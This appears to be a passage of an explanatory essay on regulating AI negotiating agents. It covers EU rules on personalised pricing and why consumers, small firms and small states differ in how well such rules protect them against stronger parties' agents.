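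A seller's agent might also use a customer's profile to estimate the most that person would pay. The proposal limits such personalised pricing only when harm is likely and the seller is reasonably certain that the customer is a child or otherwise vulnerable. Most adults would get no protection from a seller that had worked out their maximum price.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, says the proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with such agents. The European Parliament and the member governments had not taken positions when the Commission published the text. The rules would not apply until a year after they became law.

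### Why such rules rarely reach states

Consumers are the easiest group to protect because so many use the same few products. If a regulator makes one provider change its agent, millions of negotiations change at once. Individual consumers also don't have to prove much, since the FTC or the European Commission can look for a pattern across all of them.

Small firms get less protection than consumers. A company with three employees that sells shopping carts to Walmart is not a consumer, so the EU's rules on unfair practices towards consumers do not cover it. It can still go to court over a broken contract, and competition authorities can stop its customers from pooling confidential data. If it bought the same AI agents as consumers, it would also benefit indirectly from the records and safeguards built into them.

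Governments have no regulator above them that can demand a rival's negotiating records. A ministry is unlikely to say which model it uses, and inspectors could not check what it runs on a classified network. If a large state broke a promise to a small one to use only a certain kind of AI agent, the small state would probably never know. Such rules therefore depend on the stronger side's consent.

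The large state may sometimes accept a mediator out of self-interest. If its better delegate would win it $18 million of the $30 million surplus, it would get $3 million less from a mediator that splits the surplus equally. Accepting the mediator is still worthwhile if the small state would otherwise be more than about 17 per cent likely to walk away.

The small state can adopt some protections on its own. It can run every draft through an automatic check and forbid its delegate to sign anything. Many countries also require their parliament to approve a treaty after ministers have signed it, which creates a cooling-off period that can last months. The small state's analysts could use that time to test the text with any better tools released since the talks.
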